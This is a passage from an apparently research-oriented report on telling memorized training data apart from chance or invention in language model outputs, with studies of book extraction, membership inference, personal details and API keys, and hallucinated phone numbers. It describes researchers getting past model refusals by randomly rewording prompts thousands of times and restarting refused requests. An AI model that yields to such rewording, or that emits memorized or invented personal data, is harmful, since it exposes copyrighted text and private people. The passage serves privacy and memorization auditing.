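Nasr and colleagues then took the 1,000 longest strings and gave a related OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed 75% of them exactly. This is further evidence that ChatGPT had not produced the strings by chance, although some, such as a website's terms of service, were standard text. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% when prompted the same way, even though it had already produced all of these strings. An auditor who ran only the usual discoverable-extraction test on ChatGPT would have missed nearly all of this memorization.

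### When no match turns up

An output that matches nothing in a stand-in corpus may still be real. Nasr and colleagues searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 of them on the web. Their corpus contained only 70. An evaluator who treated every output without a corpus match as a fabrication would have misjudged more than half of the 150. Part of the gap arises because the hand search accepted nearly verbatim text, while the automatic search of the corpus required exact 50-token matches for most of an output.

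The other 344 outputs may be fabricated, but some may come from pages that have since disappeared, or from licensed or private text that was never on the public web. The method is least reliable for private text, where leaks do the most harm. If a developer trained a model on customers' private messages and the model printed one, a search of public text would find nothing, and the evaluator would record the leak as a fabrication.

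A larger corpus reveals more matches, but adding public web pages would still not supply the text of a private message. With 200 gigabytes of text instead of nine terabytes, the team would have found a little under 20% of the matches. They estimate that doubling the corpus would reveal about 20% more, provided the new text resembled the old.

The choice of corpus can also distort comparisons between models. Mistral 7B produced 13 times as many distinct matching strings as Falcon 7B in the same number of generated tokens. If the corpus resembled Mistral's training data more closely than Falcon's, Mistral would seem to have memorized more even if it hadn't. Nasr and colleagues think the difference is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

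Short strings raise the opposite problem, because they can match a large corpus too easily. The team looked for apparent personal details in 15,000 of ChatGPT's outputs and searched the corpus for each one. Of the outputs with such details, 85.8% contained at least one that was in the corpus, whereas fewer than 2% of the email addresses GPT-Neo generated were in the Enron emails. The corpus is nine terabytes of web text, so it covers far more people than one company's mail. But finding a name or a birthday somewhere in it doesn't show that the model attached that detail to the right person.

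### The argument from improbability

A match with public text shows that the output exists outside the model. To conclude that the model trained on it, the evaluator has to rule out coincidence. The argument has four premises:

1. The output is long.
2. Many other continuations would have been about as plausible.
3. The prompt did not supply the text, and neither did anything the system looked up while answering.
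4. The evaluator did not try very many prompts.

If all four hold, a model that had never seen the text would almost certainly not have produced it. The rough formula from Zhang and colleagues, prompts tried divided by plausible outputs, estimates the chance that it would. The text a model prints is the one it ranks first among the U plausible outputs for the prompt. If a model that never saw the text is equally likely to rank any of them first, each prompt has a 1/U chance of producing it by luck, and P prompts have a chance of at most P/U.

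Length matters because it increases U. If a model had two equally plausible choices for every token, there would be 1,024 possible 10-token outputs and about 10¹⁵ possible 50-token outputs. An evaluator who tried 1,000 prompts would probably get a given 10-token string by luck, but would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting a given 50-token string.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate a strong case with a *New York Times* article about bounties offered for killing coalition soldiers in Afghanistan. Given the opening words, ChatGPT continued with the article's exact text, although there were countless other plausible ways to finish the sentence.

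### Which premise fails

A long output is not enough to show memorization if the second premise fails. After "1 2 3 4", the only likely continuation is "5 6 7 8", so U is about 1 however far the model counts. The same is true of the alphabet and the ten times table. If the prompt is an instruction to repeat a string, the third premise fails, and the output is evidence only that the model can copy.

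A model that recites a famous text such as Poe's "The Raven" has very probably memorized it, but the recitation is no evidence that the developer used a certain anthology, or a recent novel that quotes the poem. Almost any large sample of the web contains many copies of the poem, so the possible continuations of its opening words are not equally likely for a model trained on such a sample. The second premise therefore fails for a claim about one particular source.

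Short strings such as phone extensions usually fail the first premise because they have few possible values. A web address containing a long random code can have too many possible values to guess, even if it takes up fewer tokens than a sentence. Nasr and colleagues extracted working web addresses of this kind and an exact bitcoin address, and both are good evidence of memorization despite being short.

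The fourth premise needs care when an evaluator searches a whole corpus. The formula applies to a text chosen in advance, but each of ChatGPT's outputs could have matched any passage in nine terabytes of text. In the worst case, this multiplies the false positive rate by the number of passages, over a trillion. The real increase is much smaller, because few of those passages would be plausible after a given prompt. Nasr and colleagues' check on new articles measures how long accidental matches get in practice.

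In practice nobody can count the plausible outputs, and Zhang and colleagues leave their exact definition open. One can at least avoid assuming that they are equally likely by replacing 1/U with q₀, the probability that a model trained without the text would produce it on one attempt:

false positive rate ≤ number of attempts × q₀

An outsider can't measure q₀ directly for a model whose training data is secret, though scores on comparable unseen text give some idea of it. For a 50-token passage of unusual prose, q₀ is so small that even a poor estimate is good enough, but for a first.last@company.com address it could be close to 1.

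### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues relied on this argument in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. They gave each model the opening words of a book, told it to continue, and kept asking for more without supplying further text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers randomly altered the wording of the instruction, up to 10,000 times, until a reply roughly matched the next words of the book.

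A strict match criterion was important because the outputs ran to tens of thousands of words, and some ordinary phrases were bound to coincide with the book. The researchers found the longest run of words that appeared in both texts, then repeated the search on either side of it. They joined runs at most two words apart and discarded any block shorter than 20 words. They then joined the remaining blocks that were at most ten words apart and discarded any shorter than 100 words. Words in the gaps did not count, and neither did passages in the wrong order.

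The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book reproduced | Longest block (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but for most combinations of book and model the figure was 10% or less. Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the models, because they chose different settings for each one to extract as much text as possible. GPT-4.1's score was low partly because of refusals. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers extracted more by restarting from the opening of each chapter and repeating refused requests.

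The 100-word minimum makes these figures conservative. Most of the coverage in the earlier study of five-word runs would not count here. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* because its wording differed from the book's, although its output had the right characters in much the same scene. The criterion would not suit personal records, because most are far shorter than 100 words and a wrong phone number could go unnoticed in the gap between two joined blocks.

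None of the four developers has published its training data, so the researchers had to argue that the books were in it. All thirteen books are in Books3, a collection of pirated e-books that circulated widely from 2020, well before the models' training cutoffs. The prompts supplied only a sentence or two. The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words, while the usual 50-token test requires about 38. They conclude that memorization is by far the most plausible explanation.

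That conclusion seems right, because even 10,000 altered instructions are negligible next to the number of ways a 100-word passage of a novel could continue. The researchers also used the altered instructions only to get a model started and did not count the first rough match as extraction.

Their negative control adds little to the evidence for memorization, which comes from the length of the matches. They tried the same procedure on *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, and all four models failed at the first step. But this is a single book, and the procedure ended before any model had written a long text to compare with it. All four also failed at that step on *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012, so failing there doesn't distinguish a new book from an old one.

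Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the text they extracted was in the training data, not that the rest of each book was. This limit is sensible because a model could learn a few well-known pages from websites that quote them. If a model reproduces nearly a whole novel, it must have trained on nearly all of the novel's text in some form, but the output can't show whether the developer used a pirated or purchased copy.

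### Membership inference as a filter

Carlini and colleagues used forms of membership inference to sort GPT-2's outputs. These methods are useful for sorting because a wrong guess adds only one more search. If a third of the candidates turn out to be real training data, the evaluator has saved a great deal of work without needing to know the filter's exact error rate.

Anyone who accuses a developer of training on a particular text has to show that their test rarely flags texts the model never saw. Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders can't show this when the training data is secret, because they can't retrain the model without the text and can't be sure that other texts are a fair comparison.

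They make exceptions for owners who prepared in advance, either by planting a random string and ranking it against the strings they could have planted instead, or by adding a watermark. To add a watermark, software uses a secret random key to divide a model's vocabulary into green and red tokens, then generates or rewrites text so that green tokens are more common than usual. A model trained on enough of this text picks up a slight preference for green tokens. In one example, a passage had 28 green tokens when about 9 were expected. A count that high would occur by chance about 7 times in 100 trillion. Watermarks can't help someone whose phone number has been on an ordinary web page for years.

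Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, measured how much membership inference methods help an attacker who knows the beginning of a training text and wants the rest. They took 1,000 sequences that each occur once in The Pile, gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of each, and generated 20 candidate continuations per sequence. They then used eleven scoring methods to pick the most likely candidate.

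Picking the most probable continuation was right 50.8% of the time. The best of the more elaborate methods reached 51.0%, and several did worse. The pattern was the same for 15,000 sequences and for models of other sizes. With every method, about half of the selected continuations were wrong, even though the people who compiled the test sequences had chosen fairly easy ones to extract.

The methods were more useful for deciding whether to accept the selected continuation. The best method compares the continuation's probability after its true prefix with its probability without the prefix, much as prior-aware memorization does. It scored a correct continuation above a wrong one in about 88% of random pairings, compared with 83% for probability alone. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong continuations, it accepted 41% of the correct ones.

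In this test, the filter would accept about 208 correct continuations and 25 wrong ones, so 89% of the accepted continuations would be correct. It would also reject about 300 correct ones. This filter suits an evaluator who wants a short list of likely leaks, but counting only the accepted continuations would understate the risk.

The 89% also depends on what share of the guesses are real. If only 10 of an attacker's 1,000 guesses are real, the same filter would accept about four of those and 50 of the others, so more than nine in ten accepted guesses would be wrong. An outsider testing a model whose training data is secret usually doesn't know this share, and therefore can't say how likely an accepted guess is to be real.

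### Confidence and repetition

An evaluator who can't find a phone number anywhere may still believe it because the model gives it a high probability or generates it repeatedly. A high probability is some evidence that a number is correct. When Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails, the models gave a correct phone number a higher probability than a wrong one in about 91% of random pairings. But the researchers knew which numbers were correct, so they could use them to choose a threshold. When the training data is secret, an evaluator may have no known cases to use, and a threshold that suits one model may be far too low for another.

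Repetition is harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person, which was a good sign of fabrication. But memorized strings don't always recur either. More than 93% of the memorized strings that Nasr and colleagues got from ChatGPT appeared only once, because the prompts didn't target any particular text, so keeping only repeated strings would have discarded most of the genuine ones. With greedy decoding, the same prompt always gives the same output, so repetition isn't evidence of memorization.

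A false statement can also become more probable because the model trained on it. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studies a late stage of training in which a model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. If the answer is correct, training makes the whole text more probable, including any false statements in the reasoning. In the paper's example, a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts the claim, and then correctly gives Mount Everest as its answer.

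In one study, researchers trained six open models on questions about general knowledge or long texts, and used another model to pick out false statements from the reasoning. They turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question with that statement among the options, and tested versions of the models saved before and after training on it. On average, the models chose the false statement 4.83 percentage points more often after training, compared with 0.17 points more often for false statements from questions outside the training set. The increase was almost the same when a statement was retracted later in the reasoning. The models also became less likely to decline to answer.

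Such a statement blurs the distinction between memorization and fabrication, because the model generated it and then memorized it in training. It may not appear in any outside document. If the statement were an invented phone number, repeated sampling might suggest a leak, and a comparison with models trained without the statement would show memorization, even though nobody's record had leaked.

The study doesn't show how often this happens with personal details. The average effect is small, the questions were not about private people, and choosing an option from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. But Atmakuru and Goyal found that the false statements also became more probable as direct continuations of the original question, which is closer to ordinary use. Repetition is therefore weak evidence for a record that nobody can find elsewhere. Agreement between models from different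 developers would be somewhat stronger evidence, as long as neither model had trained on the other's output.

### How courts have treated the evidence

Researchers outside a company have a model's outputs but not its training data. In some copyright lawsuits, however, defendants concede that the training data contain copies and defend this as fair use, an exception to copyright, as Lemley and Cooper explain. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, two such US cases from June 2025, authors objected to the use of their books for training. Both courts ruled for the developers on fair use, with some limits. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judgments also note that the authors had no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works.

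Those remarks concern the evidence in the two cases and don't establish that the models had memorized nothing. A systematic search can produce very different evidence, such as the nearly complete novels extracted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extraction can also fail for a book known to be in the training data, as it did with Kadrey's own novel.

Some other plaintiffs, authors who sued OpenAI, offered ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books as evidence that it had trained on them. This proves little because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a model could learn to summarize a book from its Wikipedia page without training on the book.

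Claims based on similar wording have gone further. In 2025, a federal court in New York refused to dismiss *The New York Times*'s claim that outputs of OpenAI's and Microsoft's models were substantially similar to its articles. The court also let similar claims continue in another case against OpenAI. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge asks whether it could succeed if the allegations are true, so neither decision settles whether the outputs prove memorization.

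In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics and held that its outputs infringed copyright. OpenAI has appealed. Ahmed and colleagues cite the case as an example of simple prompts being enough to extract the text. An exact verse is good evidence that a model memorized the words, but it does little to show where the developer got them, because lyrics are widely quoted online.

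Lemley and Cooper report that more than a hundred copyright lawsuits over generative AI were pending by August 2026. Courts may give less weight to text extracted by trying thousands of altered instructions, because ordinary users don't do this, and that could affect who is held liable. The number of attempts has little bearing on whether the model memorized a 100-word passage, since even thousands of attempts would almost never reproduce one by chance.

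## Names, email addresses, phone numbers and passwords

Personal details are the hardest outputs to classify because they are short and often follow a pattern. A model may guess someone's email address on the first try without having memorized it, whereas luck can't plausibly explain how it reproduced a 100-word passage from a novel.

### Recall, inference and invention

Suppose an evaluator prompts a model with "Dana Reyes works at Enron. Her email address is", and 70% of the company's addresses have the form firstname.lastname@enron.com. A model that has learned this format will be right 70% of the time, even if it has never seen her address. But a random guess at her ten-digit phone number has a one-in-10-billion chance of being right if the prompt contains none of the digits.

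How strongly a correct answer supports memorization depends on a ratio:

strength of evidence = P(correct if memorized) / P(correct if not memorized)

If the model always reproduces a detail it has memorized, the ratio is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, for the email address and 10 billion for the phone number. An evaluator who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had memorized the address should raise that to only about 14%. The same evaluator could be practically certain that the model had memorized the phone number. Real phone numbers usually give weaker evidence, because a model can often infer the area code from a town in the prompt.

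A model can output a real person's details in three ways. It can recall a record it has memorized, infer the detail from a name, a format or a similar number, or invent a number that happens to belong to someone. If 30% of the possible numbers in an area code are in use, three in ten invented numbers will belong to a real person, though hardly ever the person in the prompt.

| Origin | Person affected | Effect of deleting the record and retraining |
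|---|---|---|
| Recall | The person in the record | Stops the output if no copies remain |
| Inference | Anyone whose detail fits the pattern | Little or none |
| Invention | Whoever has the number | None, because there is no record |

Subramani and colleagues' success with Pythia-6.9b depended heavily on the type of detail. They recovered 42 of the 214 email addresses they tested, 18 of the 127 IP addresses and only 6 of the 142 phone numbers. The models were also about five times as likely to get an area code right as a whole phone number. Both differences would be expected if the models inferred some of the details, but the study had no control for this. Email addresses are also far more common than phone numbers in The Pile, so the model had more examples of them to learn from.

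Even finding phone numbers in the training data is error-prone. The researchers' software found about 1.3 million strings in The Pile that looked like US or Canadian phone numbers without a country code. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that only about 280,000 were phone numbers. One false match was the programming constant 2147483647, which begins with 214, the area code for Dallas. An evaluator who skipped the manual check could report that a model had leaked a phone number when it had only written a common constant.

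### Early studies of personal data

Researchers used to treat a correct personal detail as a leak. Luo and colleagues discuss two influential examples, one of which is Huang, Shao and Chang (2022). That study distinguished memorization, where a model completes an email address from its original context, from association, where it produces the address from the owner's name. It found that models leaked addresses through context but were weaker at association. It also found that naming conventions made many more addresses recoverable, but it did not fully separate these guesses from recall.

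Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) classified attacks on personal data and tested defences such as differential privacy and removing personal details from the training text. Some leakage remained despite these defences, and it increased with model size and with repetition in the training data. The effect of repetition is some evidence of memorization, since the number of times an address appears shouldn't affect how easily a model can infer it from a name. The effect of model size could arise because larger models are better at guessing.

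### Measuring the clues in the prompt

Luo and colleagues went back to such tests and measured how much of each detail the prompt had already given away. They call this approach cue-resistant memorization, where a cue is any part of the answer that appears in the prompt. Their basic formula is:

overlap = longest unbroken run shared by the detail and the prompt / length of the detail

The comparison ignores capitalization and punctuation, and for phone numbers it uses only the digits. For an email address, the overlap is calculated separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, excluding endings such as ".com", and the two results are averaged, weighted by the length of each part.

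With the prompt "Dana Reyes, Enron:", the formula gives these values:

| Correct answer | Overlap |
|---|---|
| dana.reyes@enron.com | 1.00 |
| reyes.dana@enron.com | 0.71 |
| danareyes8317@gmail.com | 0.56 |
| k7qx2m@enron.com | 0.45 |
| 555-0142 | 0 |

The team then calculated the hit rate (the share of details the model got right) using only records whose overlap was below a chosen limit.

The researchers tested three multilingual models from the mGPT family, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. The models' training data, mC4, is a public collection of web text, so the researchers could take their test records from it. They chose passages in 32 languages that contained a person's name, an email address and a phone number. Each model received the 100 tokens before a detail and generated 15 more under greedy decoding. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the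 full detail appeared anywhere in those 15 tokens.

| Model size | Detail | Correct | Hit rate | Average overlap when correct | Average overlap when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | Email | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 13 billion | Phone | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion | Email | 364 | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 billion | Phone | 91 | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 560 million | Email | 111 | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
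| 560 million | Phone | 17 | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

The hit rates for email addresses and phone numbers both fell to nearly zero when the researchers kept only records with an overlap below 0.5. About half of the largest model's correct phone numbers were in French passages that contained many near-duplicate numbers.

Another test used 16,826 records whose email addresses were not in the training data. At every overlap limit, the hit rate for these unseen records was almost the same as for the training records. This is stronger evidence than the overlap scores alone, because it shows that the models could produce correct addresses without having trained on them. But at hit rates of around 1% or less, a sample of this size contains fewer than 200 successes, so a small number of memorized addresses could go undetected.

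### Prompts with only a name, or no name at all

In another test, the researchers gave the models a person's name, sometimes with one other detail, and asked for the missing email address or phone number. The 13-billion-parameter model got 172 email addresses right, a hit rate of 0.06%. Gmail addresses made up 143 of them, and the part before the @ sign was nearly always the person's name. Only three of the 172 also appeared in the test with the original context. The model never produced a correct phone number from a name alone. With an email address in the prompt it produced 12, all of them in Russian and all clear cases of inference, because the email address contained the phone number's digits.

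The team also gave the models generic requests such as "Please list some phone numbers", which contain no clues about any particular person. They collected 20,000 outputs for each language and type of detail. The largest model generated 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers that the team counted as real, about 0.3% of its total for each type. The team considers this leakage negligible.

That conclusion is less secure for the phone numbers. There are far more of them than the 118 that the model completed from context, and a prompt without clues can't have supplied the digits, but many may be invented numbers that match mC4 by chance. If one in every 357 possible numbers appears in mC4, random guessing would produce a match 0.28% of the time, which is the rate the team found. One could test this by changing the last two digits of every generated number and searching for the altered numbers.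 If they matched about as often as the originals, chance would be enough to explain the matches.

None of these details matched those recovered in the other tests. The researchers take this as further evidence that the earlier hits were inferences, but the argument is weak because a model may reproduce a memorized string after one prompt and not after another, as the tests of ChatGPT showed.

### What the overlap limit leaves out

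Luo and colleagues describe low overlap as a necessary condition for a valid test of memorization, but a model can also memorize addresses with high overlap. For example, a model may well have memorized danareyes8317@gmail.com, since the name Dana Reyes doesn't reveal the digits 8317 and a guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. A limit of 0.5 would still exclude this address because its overlap is 0.56. Treating excluded addresses as not memorized would understate the risk. They are unresolved, and comparing the true address with alternatives such as danareyes8318 could settle some of them.

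The overlap score can also understate how predictable an address is. The address reyes.dana@enron.com scores only 0.71 because the formula counts a single unbroken run, but it is completely predictable if the company puts surnames first. A low limit on overlap avoids this problem but discards more records.

A few hits, however, had little overlap. The largest model correctly completed an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20, a Swedish one with 0.33 and a Belarusian email address with none. Even if the model had inferred the English number's area code, it would guess the other seven digits by chance only once in 10 million tries, so even one such success would be unlikely among the roughly 50,000 phone numbers tested. The model probably memorized these details, although they may belong to businesses or appear on many web pages.

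Another reason for caution is that the models are small and old by current standards. The largest completed about 1% of email addresses, compared with almost 20% for Pythia-6.9b, though the two studies selected their records differently, so the gap is only a rough measure of the difference between the models. A model that rarely reproduces personal data is a poor basis for general claims about how often others memorize it. The researchers partly answer this objection by repeating earlier tests on GPT-J, which was trained on The Pile, and report that the results support their conclusion.

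Luo, Yu and colleagues tested small diffusion language models, with 170 million and 629 million parameters, trained on Enron emails. No phone number had even a 10% chance of appearing within the attempts allowed. We can infer little from this about a model a thousand times larger.

The overlap study therefore gives good reason to distrust raw counts of correct email addresses, but not to conclude that language models rarely memorize personal data. It also covers only pretraining, not fine-tuning, where a company may train a model repeatedly on a small set of customer records.

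### Email addresses in fine-tuning data

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned several models on it. Each address appeared once in the dataset, and they trained the models for three passes over it. They first confirmed that the original models did not produce the addresses in response to the test prompts. They then prompted each fine-tuned model with 25,000 random ten-token web snippets unrelated to the addresses and searched the outputs for those addresses.

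When its training data included all the addresses, GPT-2 XL produced 24 of them under greedy decoding and 283 when it sampled from its 40 most probable tokens. The prompts came from random web pages, which are unlikely to contain the addresses, so the model can't have copied many of them from the prompts. It could still have inferred them, because fine-tuning teaches it the format of Enron addresses and the names of many employees, and it may combine a common first name with a familiar surname. The original model didn't produce the addresses, but that doesn't rule out inference, because it hadn't learned the format.

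The researchers also found that an address could become extractable long after the model had trained on it, which they call assisted memorization. In their illustration, a model outputs elizabeth.mccarthy@enron.com only after training on a later passage that contains john.mccarthy@enron.com. They identified 177 such cases, removed later text that shared a name with the address, and repeated that stage of training. Only 10 of the addresses still appeared.

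This experiment shows that the later text mattered, but not whether that text helped the model recall a memorized address or supplied information it needed to guess one. Real Enron addresses that the researchers had kept out of the training data would be a good control. If the model produced those just as often, it would be guessing. The researchers trained models on 10% to 100% of the addresses, in steps of 10%, but the published counts for each model include only the addresses it had trained on.

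A different experiment gives better evidence of recall. The researchers deleted every address that the model had produced under greedy decoding, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and repeated the prompts. The retrained model did not produce the deleted addresses, although it could still learn the Enron format from the others. This result is consistent with memorization, and the experiment is close to a counterfactual test. However, the numbers are small, and greedy outputs can change between training runs for other reasons.

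Each deletion also exposed some new addresses, and the prompts produced no more after four rounds. The original model had already given these addresses relatively high probabilities. Someone who checks only that a deleted address is gone could miss that another person's address has taken its place. To rule out chance variation, the team retrained five models without deleting anything, and these revealed fewer new addresses.

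### Patients' names

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied names that appeared in a model's fine-tuning inputs but not in the answers it was trained to give. One dataset contained 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital, from which the models learned to write follow-up plans. Another contained pathology reports, and a third synthetic financial documents. Both before and after fine-tuning, the researchers gave each model the 50 tokens preceding a name and checked whether it produced the name.

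These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B under greedy decoding:

| Documents | Correct names before fine-tuning | Correct names after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic financial documents | 3,402 (1,758 distinct) | 3,601 (1,720 distinct) |
| Pathology reports | 0 | 0 |
| Discharge summaries | 1 | 1 |
| Discharge summaries, first letter supplied | 25 (15 distinct) | 91 (15 distinct) |

An evaluator who tested only the fine-tuned model would have counted 3,601 names as leaked from the financial documents, but the original model got almost as many right. The number of distinct names fell slightly after fine-tuning. The discharge summaries provide little more evidence of memorization. When given the first letter of a name, the fine-tuned model produced more correct names than the original but no more distinct ones, averaging 14 across five training runs compared with 15 before fine-tuning.

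These figures for names don't establish the substantial risk of memorization that the paper's abstract warns of. The researchers also found that fine-tuning made the correct names more probable, but training on thousands of German hospital letters should make a model better at predicting names in unseen letters too.

When the researchers described the task to the fine-tuned model as data recovery, and accepted a match with any name in the hospital's dataset, the number of matches rose from 1,604 to 46,186. The same instruction raised matches from 1,940 to 45,637 for the original model, which had never trained on the hospital's records. Nearly all of the increase must therefore have a cause other than memorization, such as common names or names copied from the prompt. It gives little support to the researchers' conclusion that the plain prompt seriously underestimates memorization.

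The two fine-tuning studies are compatible because Borkar and colleagues put the addresses in text that the models were learning to reproduce, whereas the hospital models' task didn't require them to produce names. Tests with planted codes and phone numbers also show that fine-tuning can make a model memorize arbitrary strings. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer records should expect some memorization, especially if the model learns to write out those records. When counting memorized details, the company should subtract those the model could already guess before fine-tuning.

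### Passwords and keys in code

Models that write code learn from public repositories, where programmers sometimes leave passwords and API keys. An API key is a string that identifies a program to an online service, and the service usually generates it at random. A random key of 40 letters and digits has about 5 × 10⁷¹ possible values. If a code model outputs such a key and the same key appears in a public repository, chance is not a plausible explanation for the match.

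Passwords are harder to judge because people choose them. A model that writes "admin123" in a database configuration file has probably learned that programmers often use it there. The password may appear in thousands of repositories, so a match with a file in one of them doesn't show that the model memorized that file.

Passwords are also harder to find because they have no fixed format. *Tales from the Git* (2023) explains that searches based on patterns or apparent randomness work poorly for them. It describes a detector, PassFinder, that uses one model to separate likely passwords from machine-generated secrets and ordinary strings, and another to examine the surrounding code. The study doesn't count strings with non-ASCII characters as possible passwords. An auditor who used the same rule to collect test cases would miss passwords with accented letters and could understate the risk.

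An evaluator can check a generated credential in several ways, which provide different evidence:

| Check | Random API key | Human-chosen password |
|---|---|---|
| It has the right format | Almost no evidence, since a model can invent one | Rarely applicable |
| It appears in a public repository | Strong evidence of memorization if it wasn't in the prompt | Weak evidence if the password is common |
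| The service accepts it | Strong evidence that the key is real and still dangerous | May be a lucky guess |

A key found in a repository search may not be a memorized secret. A coding assistant often receives a programmer's open files as part of its prompt, so it may have copied the key from there. The matching file may also be newer than the model's training data. Some keys are examples from official documentation, and a model can memorize these without revealing a secret.

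A key that fails a check may still be memorized, because the owner may have deleted the repository after the model trained on it, or the service may have cancelled the key. Counting only working keys gives a reasonable estimate of the immediate danger but understates memorization. Trying a stranger's credential on a live service can be unauthorized access, so it is safer to ask the service or the owner whether the key is genuine.

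### Harm without a leak

A wrong or invented detail can harm a real person even when the model has leaked no training data. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (November 2026), which summarizes a report in the Spanish newspaper *El País*, describes an engineer, Fernando, who received at least eight misdirected calls and messages in three months. A customer seeking a refund from a pharmacy sent him a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave Fernando's number as the pharmacy's. Other people contacted him about a used bicycle, a delivery of mangoes and a gynaecological laser treatment. Most of the cases with a known source involved Gemini, and one involved ChatGPT.

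The experts the newspaper consulted disagreed about the cause. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thought the number might have appeared on business web pages and entered the training data. Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a company. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, suggested the models might have invented it, because they don't generate digits evenly and may favour certain combinations. Google also said the number might be a hallucination. An ordinary Google search for it found nothing.

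Chance is very unlikely to be the cause, since a model that picked nine-digit numbers uniformly at random would almost never send eight people to the same person. But the repetition is consistent with both remaining explanations. The companies could search their training data for the digits and compare the number's probability with those of similar numbers after requests for several different businesses. If the number were far more probable than the others but appeared nowhere in the data, Hernández-Orallo's explanation would become more plausible.

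Fernando receives the calls whether the models memorized his number or invented it, and some callers have told him about private matters, including one person's medical treatment. But the cause affects the remedy. Petrini says Fernando can ask Google and OpenAI to remove the number under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. If the models invented it, the companies have no record to delete and would have to block the output instead.

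Incident databases often don't distinguish these causes. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) describes a similar case in which a user asked for a train company's number and received a private individual's. The entry, which is partly AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views, classifies this as a malfunction that led to a breach of privacy. That classification reasonably describes the harm, but the word "leaks" in the title is not evidence that the number came from the training data.

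False statements about named people can do more damage. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen, 2026) discusses a complaint that the privacy group NOYB filed against OpenAI in March 2025. ChatGPT had generated a false claim that a Norwegian man murdered two of his children and went to prison. The output gave his full name and included details that resembled his real life. NOYB sent the complaint to Norway's data protection authority, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now handling it.

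NOYB argues that such outputs violate the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. Jansen asks whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all. In his view, this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. The claim about the Norwegian man would probably qualify, because ChatGPT presented it as fact. Fernando's case is less clear, because the output was about a pharmacy rather than him, although the number led directly to him.

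The Norwegian case also shows why an evaluator may need to classify each part of an output separately. The model could have memorized the man's name and some facts about his life, or found them online, and then invented the crime. Counting the whole output as a leak would wrongly suggest that the accusation came from the training data, while counting it all as fabrication would miss any real details it revealed.
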